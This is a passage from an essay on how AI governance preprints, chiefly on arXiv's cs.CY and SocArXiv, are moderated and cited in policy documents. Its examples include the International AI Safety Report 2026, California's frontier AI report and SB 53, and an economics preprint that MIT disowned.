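Companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time. Two did so while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both lost marks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it wrote only that it may show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had cited a doubling in the speed of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but it dropped the figure in version 3.0 of its framework. The scorers evidently found it hard to keep up with the changes. In an appendix they still praise Google DeepMind for naming three safety councils, although they note elsewhere that version 3.0 no longer names them.

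Anthropic released version 3 of its framework in February 2026, too late for the study. The new version removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and explained the change at length. Version 2.2 scored 50% on the criterion about halting development, which contributed about 1.6 points to Anthropic's total. Losing those points would put Anthropic behind OpenAI, unless other parts of version 3 scored higher.

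## How policy researchers and governments use the papers

A policy institute can publish a paper on its own website the day it is ready, without a moderator or an endorsement. Posting on arXiv takes more effort, so arXiv has to offer something the website doesn't.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* hardly needed arXiv to reach governments, so its arXiv page gives a good idea of what else a posting offers. The report came out on 3 February 2026 with a British government report number and forewords by a British and an Indian minister. Three weeks later, one of its chapter leads submitted it to cs.CY. The posting added a DOI (a permanent identifier that still works if a website moves), a ready-made citation for reference software, and links to search indexes such as Google Scholar.

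arXiv also reaches engineers. A governance paper cross-listed in cs.AI goes out in a mailing to people who rarely look at a think tank's publications page. For a paper about how companies should test their models, they may be the most useful readers. Free posting and quick announcement help too, but an institute's own site already offers both.

The safety report looks like a review paper. Under arXiv's October 2025 rule, such papers need to be accepted elsewhere before they are posted, but the report's arXiv record lists no acceptance. Outside experts, companies and government nominees reviewed drafts, and the moderators may have thought that was enough.

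### The Oxford memo on AI summits

The January 2026 list includes a policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), which advised governments on how to organise the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its 30 authors came from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind. They recommended annual summits with smaller meetings in between, a bidding system for hosts, a small core staff who stay on from one summit to the next, and two tracks, one reserved for the governance of the most advanced AI.

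One memo states that it "is not an academic research paper" but a practical guide for decision-makers. Unless a journal or conference had already accepted it and the submission didn't say so, a moderator applied the position-paper rule loosely, though one case can't show how often that happens.

Velasco and colleagues wrote most of their memo before the Paris summit of February 2025, but arXiv posted it eleven months after that summit, a few weeks before the next one in India, so speed can't have been the reason for posting it. Some of the advice, such as choosing hosts two years ahead, could still be used, but it seems more likely that they wanted a lasting, searchable record.

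### SSRN, SocArXiv and institutes' own sites

Lawyers and economists often post on SSRN, a repository that the publisher Elsevier has owned since 2016. SSRN papers also reach governments. In April 2020, Overton, a company that indexes policy documents, found that documents about Covid-19 cited leading medical journals most, but also cited SSRN and the medical preprint server medRxiv (Overton, 2020).

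SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, education and law, looks like the obvious alternative for a policy writer whom arXiv has turned away. Under its *Moderation Policy* (2025), volunteers screen papers without peer review and aim to post them within three days. They accept reviews, essays and critiques, and can moderate in seven languages, whereas arXiv requires a full English version. A submitter needs a public ORCID profile (a free identity record for researchers) but no endorsement from an established author, and an institution can be the named author.

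But in November 2025, within weeks of arXiv's rule, SocArXiv paused new submissions about AI. According to its director, Philip Cohen, for about three months it rejected papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, but accepted some empirical social research on AI case by case. Papers that a journal had already accepted were exempt. Researchers with an essay arguing for the licensing of large models therefore lost both outlets at almost the same time, while those with a survey of how civil servants use chatbots could still try either.

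SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (8 March 2026) bars AI-generated text used verbatim, whereas arXiv allows it if authors take responsibility for it. SocArXiv also refuses superficial "proposed framework" papers and overviews that contribute nothing new, with exceptions for peer-reviewed work and individual appeals. Proposed frameworks are common in AI governance, so what a moderator considers superficial could affect many papers in the field.

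SocArXiv is also fairly small. Cohen reported that it accepted 3,162 papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. That is about 264 a month across all its subjects, compared with 412 entries, including cross-lists, in the cs.CY list for November 2025.

An institute's own site has none of these restrictions. The institute can publish a four-page brief there, correct it the next day or take it down. Readers have to trust the institute to keep the page working and to say what it changed.

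### What a government-backed report cites

Reference lists give the most direct evidence that official documents use preprints. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) has 1,451 references and lists the primary category beside most of the arXiv papers it cites. Of the 93 references numbered 22 to 114, 48 link to arXiv, divided as follows.

| Primary category | References |
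|---|---|
| Language processing (cs.CL) | 14 |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 7 |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 7 |
| Robotics (cs.RO) | 5 |
| Computers and Society (cs.CY) | 4 |
| Other categories, including computer vision (cs.CV) and statistics (stat.ML) | 6 |
| No category printed | 5 |

More than half the sample is on arXiv, but only four references are labelled cs.CY. Using the arXiv total to measure cs.CY's influence could overstate it twelvefold.

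The four cs.CY papers are about computing power as a means of governing AI, companies' internal use of their own models, openness about training data, and the reporting of AI evaluations. At least four more arXiv papers in the sample deal with transparency or auditing but have a different primary category. Two on the transparency of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) are in cs.LG, an index of AI agents is in software engineering, and an audit of dataset licences is in cs.CL. Another five references, about as many as to cs.CY, are to institutes' own websites, including those of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

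The sample comes from the opening chapter, which explains what general-purpose AI is and how developers build it. The chapter on risk management probably cites cs.CY more, so the category's share of the whole list may well be higher. Some papers linked to arXiv have also been peer reviewed. The audit of dataset licences, for example, appears twice, once as a 2023 preprint and once as a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

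Larger counts rely on Overton's database, which uses text mining to find references in policy documents. Studies that Overton summarises found that between 3.9% and 5.8% of journal articles had been cited in policy at least once. The share ranged from 47% of papers in development studies to 0.1% in drama and theatre. *The UK's Department for Health and Preprints* (2022), a blog post, reports that Overton had plenty of evidence of British government bodies citing medRxiv preprints. Governments will therefore cite unreviewed work, at least about health, but none of these figures is specific to cs.CY. Overton's coverage of references also varies by country, language and type of source, so a low count may just reflect gaps in the database.

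*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) adds a caution about such counts. A citation shows that research attracted the attention of policymakers, "or at least" of the people who wrote the document. This matters for the safety report because three of the four cs.CY papers in the sample have a co-author in the report's writing group. Those citations are poor evidence that the papers reached anyone new, though the writers may have cited them because they were the best papers available, and people who work on a subject are bound to cite themselves sometimes.

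### From a preprint to a rule

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their colleagues posted *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in cs.CY in February 2024. They argue that governments can influence AI development through the chips it needs, because chips are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms. The paper is reference 52 in the safety report, and Sastry is one of the report's writers. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so this citation alone could not have changed a rule.

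In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out of that request. Four of the computing-power paper's co-authors, Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, reviewed the draft.

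One of the report's eight principles concerns thresholds, the limits that determine which companies a rule covers. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", give computing cost and number of users as examples of what to measure, and advise policymakers to be ready to replace the measure. California then passed SB 53, which its supporters presented as carrying out the report's recommendations. The law's main duties apply to developers that use extremely large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

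The link from the expert report to the statute is much better documented than the link from the preprint to the expert report. A list of reviewers doesn't show what any reviewer said or whether the writers followed it. Thresholds based on computing power were also older than the preprint, since President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already contained one.

Better evidence would be a passage that changed between the draft and the final version, with a comment or citation explaining the change. California's report is a promising place to look because the group published a draft in March 2025, collected feedback and included a chapter on its changes in the final version in June. Bommasani and colleagues also considered the science of AI too immature to rely on one preferred method, so they accepted simulations, historical cases and other systematic analysis, a standard that many preprints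 could meet.

Research can also influence policy without being cited. According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments companies had made at the summits. If a preprint shaped one of those commitments, the code's text might not show it.

### Officials on the author list

Some governments' representatives are listed as authors on arXiv, though this may overstate governments' involvement. The arXiv record of the safety report lists 92 people, 60 of whom are its chair, writers and advisers. The other 32 are almost certainly its expert panel, since 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. The nominees may not all be officials, and according to Bengio and colleagues the panel "provided technical feedback only".

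The UK government commissioned the report, and staff at its AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. None of the nine staff members credited with that role is among the 92 listed authors. Counting officials among the authors would therefore include people who commented on drafts and miss people who helped to run the project. It also would not show whether their governments agreed with the contents, and the report carries a disclaimer on that point.

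### The AI-and-science preprint that MIT disowned

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. It described the introduction of an AI tool to more than a thousand scientists at an American company. According to The Decoder's summary of the paper, the tool raised the number of new materials by 44%, patent filings by 39% and product innovations by 17%.

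Officials cited the paper within months. On 27 March 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025), which prepares briefings for the US Congress, summarised it as one of three case studies of AI at work. Five days later the president of the European Central Bank cited it in a speech, *The transformative power of AI*. Lagarde (2025) used it with two other studies to argue that AI helps high performers most when the work is complex, and concluded that inequality in the labour market would probably increase. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists both citations, along with coverage in The Economist and The Wall Street Journal and praise from two leading MIT economists.

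On 16 May, MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), which stated that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Student privacy law prevented MIT from disclosing the outcome of its internal review. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, had taken their concerns to the university, which began the review in early February. Both official citations therefore appeared while MIT was investigating in confidence, and the officials had no public warning.

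MIT understood that only an author could withdraw a paper from arXiv. It had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw his, and when he did not, it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. The same day, the Congressional Research Service updated its note, *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), removing its summary of the paper and explaining why. Both studies that remain in the note found larger gains for less experienced workers, whereas Lagarde had cited the disowned paper for the opposite pattern. A stored copy of her speech has the footnote citing the paper and no correction.

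The paper's primary category was economics, not cs.CY, according to arXiv's economics list, *Authors and titles for December 2024*, and it was about productivity rather than governance. But the checks in cs.CY would probably not have stopped a similar paper. It looked like original empirical research, which the October 2025 rule does not cover, and moderators have little time for each paper and no means of checking a company's data.

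Waiting for peer review would have kept the paper out of both documents. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which had not published it by May. But waiting would also have left Lagarde with no evidence to cite for that sentence, because the other two studies she cited on the same point, about running a business and about investing, were also working papers. Governments' deadlines can be short as well. California's expert group had nine months from the governor's request to its final report, and peer review in economics can take longer than that.

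Peer review also misses problems. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, and the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug within days. The journal retracted the study less than two weeks after publication because nobody could verify the data.

Corrections also may not reach the people who write policy. "Growth in a Time of Debt", an economics paper that politicians used to justify spending cuts, appeared in 2010 in a conference issue of a leading journal. In 2013, researchers in Massachusetts exposed serious errors in it. Social Science Space later counted 320 citations to the paper in policy documents, some of them from almost a decade after the criticism came out.

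These cases weaken the argument for relying only on journals, but they don't make an unreviewed paper any safer to use. An official with a deadline can at least ask whether people outside the project can check the evidence. Outsiders can largely check the studies of AI companies' safety frameworks, because the frameworks and the reasons for the marks are public, but they couldn't check Toner-Rodgers's data.
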